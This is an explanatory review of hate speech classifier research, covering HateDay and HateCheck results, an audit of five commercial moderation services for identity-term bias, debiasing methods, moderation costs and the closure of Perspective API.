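The three headline averages have very different chance baselines. In the English HateCheck, 68.8% of the cases are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 69%. On HateDay it would score about 0.7%. The classifiers' 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore not much above chance, while their 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times chance.

Perspective's average precision was 95.1% on the English HateCheck and 10.1% on the English tweets, and the rarity of hateful tweets could account for the whole difference. Hateful texts make up 68.8% of HateCheck, compared with 0.4% of the tweets. For a rough calculation, suppose Perspective's scores for hateful texts follow a bell curve, and its scores for harmless texts follow another of the same width. To get 95.1% on HateCheck, the centres of the two curves must be about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the curves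 stay where they are and the hateful share drops to 0.4%, average precision falls to about 12%, which is within the 3.5-point margin of error of the measured 10.1%.

The low score is still a problem for platforms, because most of the tweets Perspective ranks highly among those a platform actually receives are not hateful. But the fall from 95.1% to 10.1% is not evidence that Perspective had become worse at telling hateful text from harmless text.

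One might have expected Perspective to do better on the tweets, because HateCheck's harmless cases are designed to resemble hate and most harmless tweets are nothing like it. If Perspective separated the tweets only about as well as it separated HateCheck's cases, the hateful tweets were probably harder to recognise than HateCheck's hateful sentences. For German, the same calculation predicts about 26%, assuming the German HateCheck has a similar share of hateful cases, but Perspective scored 18.8%. Some of that shortfall could be chance, but a shortfall is what one would expect if Perspective is weak on political hate.

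The calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves. When hate is this rare, the result depends on a small number of harmless tweets with very high scores, and real scores may not follow a bell curve at that extreme.

The rarity of hateful tweets also limits newer systems that do well on HateCheck. The language models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 had a balanced accuracy of about 96% on HateCheck. If such a model caught 96% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, its precision would be about 14% when 0.7% of tweets are hateful. It would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of random tweets, since they are easier to classify than HateCheck's harmless cases. But to reach 50% precision, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.7% of the non-hateful tweets.

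### What the classifiers confuse with hate

The most common mistake was to rank offensive tweets as hateful. In the first paper, an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking.

This is consistent with HateCheck, on which Perspective correctly passed 98% of sentences that swear without hate, because HateCheck gives each kind of text a fixed number of cases, however common it is on Twitter. Suppose a classifier mistakes 5% of offensive tweets for hate. For every 100 hateful Portuguese tweets there are about 1,900 offensive ones, so it would produce about 95 false alarms, nearly one for each hateful tweet. In French, the same error rate would produce only 12 or 13 for every 100 hateful tweets.

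The researchers also read the neutral tweets with the highest scores. Many quoted or mentioned hate, such as one that asked "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" Others would have been hateful with a few letters changed. A third group consisted mostly of replies that might be hateful, but only someone who had seen the earlier conversation could tell. More training on isolated tweets will not help with such replies, because both the classifier and the annotators would need to see the conversation.

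To see what hate the best classifier missed, Tonneau and colleagues looked at the hateful tweets it had not placed in its top 1%. Political hate was overrepresented among these in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in seven. Racial and religious hate were usually underrepresented. This roughly matches the makeup of academic datasets, where attacks on political groups are rarer than they are on Twitter in two-thirds of the samples.

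The researchers compared the targets of hate in existing datasets with those on Twitter for each language and country. Average precision was higher where the two matched better (a correlation of 0.76), but it did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled examples. This suggests that another 10,000 examples of hate against groups already covered would help less than a smaller set about the groups that users actually attack.

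The evidence for that advice is fairly weak. It comes from twelve samples, some of which overlap in language, and it does not separate the effect of matching targets from the effect of the prevalence of hate. India had a good match and the best result, but it also had the most hate, which raises average precision by itself. The comparison also covers all published datasets rather than those each classifier was trained on, and Perspective, which did best in most samples, was not built from academic datasets alone. A better test would train one model on several datasets of equal size that differ only in their targets.

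### When the annotators disagree

Some of the errors may come from tweets that people would label differently. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets in the first paper, but most of those tweets were plainly neutral. In the larger dataset, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.50.

Annotators disagreed much more about hateful tweets. The 2026 paper groups 423 tweets with a final label of hateful by how many of the three annotators originally chose that label.

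| Annotators who called the tweet hateful | Tweets |
|---|---|
| All three | 103 |
| Two | 151 |
| One | 169 |

In the last group, the final label came from a discussion among the annotators or from the paper's first author, who reviewed every tweet that anyone had called hateful. That was a reasonable way to apply one policy consistently, but a classifier that agreed with the other two annotators on all 169 tweets would have missed 40% of the tweets labeled hateful.

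The first paper found the same problem among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. Annotators had disagreed on a larger share of these than of hateful tweets in general, so a perfect score on HateDay is not a realistic target. It would be useful to know how highly the classifiers ranked the 103 unanimous cases, because a platform has the least excuse to miss those.

### How the older datasets misled

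Researchers had a practical reason not to use random tweets. At a prevalence of 0.7%, they would have to label about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones, or nearly 430,000 labels with three annotators per tweet. Searching for tweets that contain slurs and labeling those takes much less labeling work.

*Hate Lingo* (2018) collected tweets by searching for phrases from Hatebase, a catalogue of hateful terms, and applying further filters. Annotators judged 95.6% of a sample from one of the resulting datasets to be hateful, well over 100 times the share on HateDay. *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018) describes a similar collection of 27,330 tweets. It searched only for phrases that were very likely to signal hate, but harmless tweets still got through, so it used a classifier to remove them.

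A clean collection makes sense for studying how people express hate, which was the aim of both projects, but it is a poor test of a classifier. It contains hardly any hate without a listed phrase, such as "Venezuelans are useless", and too few of the harmless tweets that cause false alarms. Filtering with a classifier makes this worse because it removes the hateful tweets that the filter fails to recognise. A new classifier can then score well even if it misses the same kinds of hateful tweets.

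Datasets can also depend too much on a few people. In one collection that Hartmann and colleagues criticise, a single author wrote most of the sexist tweets and nearly all the racist ones. A random split puts that author's tweets in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can score better by learning that person's habits. Putting all of each author's tweets on one side of the split would prevent this, but it would leave very few racist tweets on the other side.

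The clearest evidence of harm comes from comparing classifiers on the same texts, because the share of hate is then the same for each. Scores on the academic collections cannot be compared directly with scores on random tweets, because the collections contain different amounts of hate. If the academic tests were a good guide, the classifier that did better on them would usually do better on Twitter too.

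| Language | Classifier | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | RoBERTuito | 72.6% | 8.2% |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Indonesian | DeHateBERT | 90.2% | 3.5% |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| German | GAHD | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| German | Perspective | 53.6% | 18.8% |

A company that chose its Spanish or Indonesian classifier by academic results would have picked the much worse one. The open classifiers probably had an unfair advantage in the academic tests. Tonneau and colleagues combined all the public datasets they could find for each language, and these likely include texts that the open classifiers were trained on. German is an exception, because its open classifier roughly matched Perspective on random tweets. That classifier was trained on a dataset for which annotators tried to write texts that would fool a classifier.

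Training a classifier on texts written to fool its earlier versions doesn't guarantee a high score on random tweets either. An English classifier from Facebook that was also trained this way scored 98.7% on HateCheck, above Perspective's 95.1%, but 4.2% on the random English tweets, below Perspective's 10.1%.

### Changes since 2022

HateDay covers one day, so it cannot measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date. Users invent new insults, and a war or an election can bring hate against groups that hardly appeared in the training data. A classifier trained before such an event would probably miss more hate afterwards. To measure the effect, someone would need to label a random sample from a later day in the same way and run the same classifiers on both samples. This has become harder on Twitter, now called X, because researchers lost broad access to its data after Elon Musk bought the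 company in October 2022.

For the 2026 paper, Tonneau and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the old tweets. They gave it a definition of hate speech with each tweet and asked for a yes or no. Much like the older classifiers, it found a large share of the hate, but only with very low precision.

The prompt may have caused some of these false alarms. In it, the researchers told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence. GPT-5.1 also gave no scores, so the researchers could not raise the threshold to see whether its most confident answers were more reliable. The result is good evidence against letting this model delete tweets with this prompt, but weaker evidence about what a language model could do with a narrower definition. OpenAI has also released newer models since.

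Tests on other kinds of text can't replace tests on a random sample of tweets. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an experiment on hate speech written by language models and reports that detectors are less accurate on text written by people.

### What human review would cost

A classifier with low precision can still be useful if people check what it flags. Half of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study were in the top 3.2% of scores, so moderators who start with the highest scores find hate much faster than if they read tweets at random.

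Tonneau and colleagues estimated moderators' workload as the share of tweets they must read, which equals recall × prevalence / precision. If moderators read the top 1% of tweets, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. If they read the top 10%, they would catch 70% to 90% in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, 10% meant 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators read 10% of tweets, with a prevalence of 0.4% and a recall of 80%, the formula gives a precision of 3.2%, so they would read about 31 tweets to find one hateful tweet.

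The 2026 paper estimates the staff and money this workload would require. It assumes that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators check each tweet. A thousand moderators could then check about 267,000 tweets a day, or roughly 0.5% of those in English. The paper sets pay at $20 an hour in the United States and reduces it where prices are lower, down to $4.53 for Arabic, based on prices in Egypt.

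| Goal across eight languages | Three moderators per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | One moderator per tweet, 200 tweets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue | 2.8% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 7.9% | 1.3% |

The second goal requires reviewing fewer tweets because most hateful tweets get little attention. About two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and 11% received 80% of the engagement. The simulation therefore ranks each tweet by its hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus its interactions. A tweet with no interactions gets a rank score of zero and goes to the back of the queue, however hateful it is.

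Tonneau and colleagues conclude that much stronger moderation is affordable, since British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue. The paper puts the cost of the second goal at 2.9% of revenue, but its detailed cost table supports 7.9% under the main assumptions. The higher figure is below the British maximum but above the European Union's maximum of 6%. The comparison somewhat understates the researchers' case, because neither law covers all eight languages worldwide. The cost for English alone would be 1.3% of revenue.

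The estimates of prevented engagement are probably too optimistic, because the simulation uses interactions from the first ten minutes to choose which tweets to review and then counts those same interactions as prevented, although they have already happened. Choosing tweets this way works only if early attention predicts later attention. A tweet that nobody noticed at first but that a celebrity shared the next day would count as harmless. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, which is doubtful given how often the trained annotators disagreed. Its costs include wages but not management, training or offices.

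Twitter had far fewer moderators than these plans require. The researchers estimate that its staff could have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate in the six languages with published figures. This estimate uses the moderator numbers Twitter reported in 2023 and assumes that 31% of the work concerned hate speech. Users would have had meaningful protection in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

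Five months after the sampled day, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone from Twitter, including those that users had deleted themselves. After accounting for differences such as language and account age, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Half of the adult tweets were gone, mostly because Twitter had suspended the accounts. Turkish tweets raised that share considerably, with 395 of 545 adult tweets gone, but adult tweets were still 17 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable neutral ones.

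The cost estimates also depend on Perspective, which is about to close, because the simulated moderators in all eight languages read tweets in order of their Perspective scores. Going by the first paper's results, a platform that switched to the best open classifier would lose little in German or English. But average precision would fall from 34.1% to 11.6% in Spanish and from 14.5% to 3.1% in Portuguese, so moderators in those two languages would have to read many more tweets to find the same amount of hate.

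## An audit of five commercial moderation services

Perspective was the only commercial service in the HateDay tests. For the audit *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues compared five such services in 2024: OpenAI's moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. They concluded that all five rely too much on words that name a group, so they flag harmless text about gay, Black, Jewish or Muslim people and miss hate that doesn't name the group.

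The companies do not let outsiders inspect their models, so the researchers could only send in text and record the scores. They sent over five million requests. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), an interview about the audit, Hartmann said the work took more than a year. He was especially concerned that many websites use the same few services, so one service's mistake can appear on every site that uses it.

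### Error rates by service

The researchers used four English datasets. Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, has longer comments and mostly open abuse. HateXplain has short posts that are also openly abusive. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has real posts that often rely on stereotypes. ToxiGen consists largely of sentences written by a language model, with implicit hate and few slurs. The services use different categories, so the researchers chose those that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them.

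In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service (tested 2024) | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |
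| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |

Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts, and most missed far more hate in ToxiGen and SBIC than in the other two datasets. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. On a dataset that is half hateful, that miss rate and OpenAI's false positive rate would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% would fit the reported accuracy and would be about the same as Amazon's.

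The datasets contain far more hate than an ordinary comment section. If 1% of a site's comments were hateful and the services had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, about 19% of the comments Perspective flagged would be hateful, and about 4% of those OpenAI flagged.

Some of the misses depend on the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had a ROC AUC of 82.9%, so it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. It still missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences because it gave most of them low scores. A lower threshold would catch many of them but cause more false alarms. Google's ROC AUC on HateXplain was 52.2%, barely better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help much.

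Perspective's result on Civil Comments may also overstate how well it works. Its ROC AUC was 97.2% on that dataset and between 70% and 83% on the others. Jigsaw reports 97% to 99% from its own tests. Jigsaw made both the service and the dataset, so it may have trained Perspective on very similar comments.

### Error rates by target group

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using pinned ROC AUC. For each group, they mixed texts about that group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset, then measured how well each service ranked the mixture. The table shows the results on ToxiGen. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

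| Target group | Amazon | OpenAI | Perspective | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86% | 82% | 90% | 71% | 76% |
| Asian people | 80% | 86% | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Disabled people | 80% | 93% | 82% | 68% | 41% |
| Black people | 68% | 87% | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| Latino people | 71% | 86% | 72% | 57% | 73% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 86% | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| Muslims | 75% | 85% | 86% | 61% | 50% |
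| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 86% | 73% | 49% | 57% |

Averaged over the five services, results were worst for LGBTQIA+ people on both ToxiGen and Civil Comments. The paper's text says the services did second-best on Black people, but in its own numbers for Civil Comments, the average for Black people is the second-lowest. Small differences may be due to chance, since ToxiGen has only 202 sentences about women.

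The paper gives few false positive and false negative rates for individual groups. It reports that the services often flagged harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. But according to the abstract, the services missed implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people in particular. Without the full rates, readers cannot tell which group the services protect least.

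### Changing one word

A service might do badly on texts about a group because those texts are harder to classify, so the researchers also tested the effect of the group names themselves. They replaced the name of a marginalised group with the name of a dominant one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Using 34 terms, they made 25,738 pairs this way from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

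"Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The word "gay" added 0.24 on average, one of the largest effects. A sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would then score 0.54 with "gay", enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Amazon had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared in hateful sentences, where other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. OpenAI had the smallest gaps overall.

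Terms for Asian and Latino people often lowered the score. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, while "Being white is fun" scored 0.33. The researchers suggest that the services' training data contained too little hate speech against Asian and Latino people, which would also explain why the services fail to detect it. But "white" is an unusual baseline, because it often appears in racist writing and may itself raise the score. A service could therefore penalise "Black" and "white" equally and seem fair. Comparing both with a sentence that names no race would reveal this.

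The swap test says almost nothing about disabled people. The templates did not include them, and only 31 of the HateXplain pairs did.

### Measuring the influence of a single word

Hartmann and colleagues then looked at which words had caused the errors. They used SHAP, which divides a text's score among its words, based on an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP replaces different combinations of words with a placeholder, records how the score changes and averages each word's effect.

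In an invented example, a text has two words, "gay" and "friend". The service scores it 0.10 with both words hidden, 0.60 with only "gay" visible, 0.05 with only "friend" visible and 0.45 with both visible. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.50 when "friend" is hidden and by 0.40 when it is visible, so the influence of "gay" is the average, 0.45. The influence of "friend", calculated the same way, is −0.10. The two influences add up to 0.35, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.45.

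The number of combinations doubles with each word. An 18-word sentence, the average length in ToxiGen, has 262,144. Testing them all would take three days at Perspective's limit of one request per second, or cost about $105 at Microsoft's price of $0.40 per 1,000 requests. SHAP therefore estimates each word's influence from a sample of combinations. Even so, it took over a million requests, and the researchers were able to run it only on the errors in ToxiGen and HateXplain.

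The words "gay", "Jews", "Muslim" and "black" were among those that did most to push harmless text over the threshold. Of the 50 most influential words for Google, 26 named a group. Words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had often lowered the scores of hate speech that the services missed. Amazon flagged a sentence saying that no evidence supports the belief that gay people are more prone to mental illness. The words "lesbians" and "gay" had raised the sentence's score, and "no evidence" had not lowered it enough.

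The researchers ran SHAP only on errors, so the results cannot show whether the same words influenced correct decisions just as much. The swap test is better evidence that group names raise scores, because it also covers sentences the services got right.

### What kinds of text the services got wrong

Two of the researchers read 928 of the wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 of the missed ones, and sorted them by type. The table shows the main types as a percentage of each service's errors.

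| | Amazon | OpenAI | Perspective | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 15 | 6 | 27 | 18 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 35 |
| Slur in a non-hateful context | 16 | 13 | 23 | 16 | 5 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dialect | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
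| Flag was right, or reader unsure | 13 | 23 | 24 | 11 | 20 |
| **Missed** | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Hate phrased as description or opinion | 21 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| Unusual name for the group | 15 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Text was harmless, or reader unsure | 25 | 30 | 23 | 19 | 29 |

These are shares of errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. If a dataset contains little counter-speech, a service could flag all of it and still have a small number in that row. HateCheck's fixed set of counter-speech cases is better for measuring this. The audit adds real examples. Amazon, for instance, flagged a post complaining that white people use a racial slur and then pass it off as dark humour.

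The rows about doubtful errors show that treating dataset labels as the truth can cause correct decisions to be counted as errors. About a quarter of Perspective's supposed false positives were texts that the readers found hateful or could not judge. Hartmann and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using only texts on which annotators agreed. The readers' judgments are uncertain too, since their kappa was about 0.6 even without the texts that either of them was unsure about. They could also see which words SHAP had highlighted, which may have made them more likely to blame a group name for an error.

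### A possible flaw in the Google result

Google's service had by far the most false positives. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were false positives. Hartmann and colleagues urged Google to recalibrate the service.

The way the researchers combined Google's scores may be partly responsible. Google scores text in 16 categories, and several are topics rather than types of abuse, including "Religion & Belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & Weapons". The paper lists all 16 among its hate speech categories and does not specify which ones the researchers kept for each dataset. If they kept "Religion & Belief", any sentence about Jews could get a high score, hateful or not.

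This would explain several odd results. Google did worst on text about disabled people, Jewish people and Muslims, which would often fall under health or religion. Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" barely changed its scores, which puzzled the researchers but makes sense if both words count as religion. The words that pushed harmless text over the threshold included "tax", "weapon", "Hindu" and "Mormon". Rerunning the test with only the categories for toxic, insulting and derogatory text would show whether this explanation is right.

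A paying customer could easily make the same mistake. Google warns in its documentation, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", and leaves users to choose and test their own thresholds. Only Perspective came with detailed advice on thresholds.

### How one word causes both errors

Perspective missed a ToxiGen sentence that names no group but claims a link between the amount of melanin in people's skin and their intelligence. "Black" was also one of the five words that contributed most to its false positives on ToxiGen. A small made-up classifier shows how the two problems are connected.

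The classifier starts every sentence at −2, adds 2.5 for "Black" and 0.5 for "intelligence", and converts the sum to a score with the formula from the breast-screening example. It flags any sentence that scores above 0.5.

| Sentence | Score | Score if "Black" counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "My Black neighbours are having a barbecue" (harmless) | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| A claim that people with more melanin have less intelligence (hateful) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
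| A claim that Black people have less intelligence (hateful) | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The classifier flags the harmless sentence about a barbecue and misses the racist claim about melanin. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because the barbecue sentence has the higher score. If the developer removes the weight on "Black", the barbecue sentence passes, but so does the openly racist claim in the last row. A threshold of 0.15 would then catch both racist claims, but it would also flag every harmless sentence about intelligence. The classifier needs to learn what a sentence says about people, which it cannot do with a single weight for each word.

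Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). AutoMod held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but allowed a message calling for trans students to be put in a separate class so that they would "not gross me out".

### Where the reliance on group names comes from

Jigsaw's own researchers had found the problem years before the audit. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues reported that an early toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They measured this with templates, some of which appear in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019). A classifier should score "Being [identity] is wonderful" as harmless and "I hate [identity]" as toxic, whatever the group. Sentences made from the same template differ only in the group's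 name, so any difference in their scores comes from the name.

The main cause was the choice of training examples. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) attributes Perspective's high scores for words such as "gay" and "woman" to training comments that often mention these groups disrespectfully. HateXplain has the same imbalance. Of the posts that Hartmann and colleagues used for the swap test, 85% were hateful, as were 97% of those with Muslim terms. A classifier trained on those posts could learn to treat "Muslim" as a sign of hate even if every label were correct.

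The labels in training data are part of the problem with dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises two 2019 studies on African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias with all five datasets they tried.

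Sap and colleagues also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those annotators were less likely to call it offensive. This suggests annotators had misread some tweets. But some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower ratings are not necessarily right.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, while the annotators' own race made no difference. Screening or training all annotators might therefore do more to correct the labels than hiring Black annotators would.

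Critics have questioned how these studies identify dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls inferring it from written text "tricky and contended". A common tool, described in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), was trained on 60 million tweets to estimate how likely a tweet is to be in each of four varieties of English. If it mistakes certain topics or swear words for dialect, studies that use it will overstate the bias. Such errors cannot explain the whole finding, though, because Sap and colleagues saw a similar gap for tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American.

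A model could pick up bias from its general language training as well as from the labelled abuse it sees later. To separate the two sources, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) first has a model fill the gap in phrases such as "gay people are ..." and measures how negative its answers are. It then trains the model to detect toxicity and measures how often the model flags harmless comments that mention each group. The paper favours tackling bias at the later stage. The HateCheck results point the same way, since two BERT models with the same design failed on different groups after training on different tweets.

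### What debiasing achieved

Jigsaw retrained Perspective with methods from the 2018 work. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares the first version of Perspective's toxicity score with the sixth, using 77,000 template sentences and 50 identity terms. The sixth version gave fewer high scores to harmless sentences with words such as "gay" and "transgender", but some bias remained.

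Another method, from *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020), weights training examples so that a group's name no longer predicts the label. Suppose 10% of all comments are abusive, but 60 of the 100 that mention "gay" are. To bring that 60% down to 10%, each harmless comment with "gay" must count 13.5 times as much as each abusive one. The method needs only a list of identity terms, and Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced bias without significantly hurting performance on new data. In this example, though, the classifier would depend heavily on 40 harmless comments, which might not cover the range of ordinary speech about gay people.

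Dialect shows in spelling and grammar as well as vocabulary, so a list of terms does not help with it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training instead. One part of the system learns to detect hate speech while another learns to predict the dialect from the same internal representation of the text. The system is trained to make hate speech easy to detect and dialect hard to predict. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English, with only a small loss in hate speech detection.

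The measured loss of accuracy from such methods can be misleading. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* points out that ordinary test sets have the same bias as the training data. If nearly every test comment with "gay" is abusive, a classifier gains accuracy by relying on the word, and one that stops relying on it seems to get worse. If the labels are biased, some of the debiased classifier's correct answers could even count as errors.

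Debiasing may still make a classifier miss more hate. In the 2024 audit, neutral mentions of a group caused only 6% of Perspective's false positives, the lowest share of the five services, but Perspective also missed the most hate in ToxiGen and SBIC. By 2025, its HateCheck results had also become better on harmless text and worse on hate. This could happen if the classifier learned to ignore group names without learning other signs of hate, or if its scores became lower overall. Comparing old and new versions at the same false positive rate would show which explanation is right.

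### Audits of newer systems

The audited products are now several years old (Google's model dates from August 2023 and OpenAI's from March 2023), and companies have since replaced some of them. OpenAI's near-perfect HateCheck score in 2025 is encouraging, but HateCheck consists mostly of short, explicit statements, so the score doesn't show whether the service still misses the implicit hate in ToxiGen.

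Twitch's AutoMod did no better when Shukla and colleagues tested it in December 2024 and January 2025. They set up streams that only they could see and had chatbots post messages from four datasets. Unlike the five services, AutoMod reports which part of a message caused it to act, so they didn't need SHAP to find the trigger.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages overall and 6.8% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, it caught all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. Some other messages, most of them containing slurs, appeared in neither the chat nor AutoMod's records. Twitch had probably removed them at an earlier stage, so the site as a whole may block more hate than AutoMod does.

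Shukla and colleagues note that the five-service audit used datasets and methods similar to their own, which they take as further validation of their approach. But the overlap limits how far the two audits can confirm each other, because both used ToxiGen and SBIC, and any labeling errors in those datasets would affect both.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compares seven systems, including Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In tests on over 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, the systems often scored the same sentence very differently, especially for certain groups. According to the researchers' own institution, the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences of praise, while others gave more weight to the overall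 meaning.

Some of these differences come from policy rather than error. PsyPost reports that Mistral's service and Perspective were more likely than the others to flag positive sentences about groups such as "white nationalists". The study counts these flags as false positives, but many moderators would want to remove praise for white nationalists. A website that replaces Perspective with another service may therefore unintentionally change its rules about whom users can praise or attack.

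## Perspective API: a score that changed without notice

Jigsaw plans to switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026, so every website that uses it will have to replace it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool now that AI has advanced, and that Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service.

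Researchers will also lose a tool that many used to track how rude online discussions were or to rank language models by toxicity. Such work requires the same text to get the same score each time, but Perspective's scores changed when Jigsaw retrained the model, sometimes without an announcement.

### What the service returned and who used it

Perspective scored each text for toxicity and other attributes, such as insult and threat. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had tried to drive off the internet. The first version worked only in English, but the service eventually covered 18 languages.

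The figure of 500 million requests a day comes from Jigsaw (2021), which also named some of the API's users. The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should read first, and the gaming platform FACEIT used them to warn or ban players. Other sites warned people before they posted. In a study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40% of the people who got a warning changed their comment.

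Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by how they used Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it or compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training text. The other 18 were critiques. Perspective was free and fast, and as more researchers used it, others had more reason to choose it, because they could compare their results with earlier ones.

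### What the annotators were told

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for annotators required only one of these. Annotators could therefore label a crude joke that everyone enjoys as toxic, even though it doesn't meet the public definition. The classifier learned from these labels, so its scores covered more kinds of comments than the public definition led users to expect.

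Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity reliably drives people away. They cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. This can still be consistent with Jigsaw's definition, because an argument can attract spectators while driving away the person under attack. But it suggests that toxicity affects readers differently, which a single score for the text cannot reflect.

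The review also cites a test of Perspective as a measure of political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgments at any threshold.

### Correcting a score for prevalence

Because Jigsaw normalised the scores to an even mix of toxic and harmless text, as Hartmann and colleagues report, a score of 0.8 corresponds to only about a 4% chance of toxicity on a site where 1% of comments are toxic. A formula gives the corrected chance for any score s and prevalence p, provided that the scores are perfectly calibrated on the even mix and only the prevalence differs:

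sp / (sp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

For a score of 0.9 and a prevalence of 10%, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the result is 50%.

| Perspective score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

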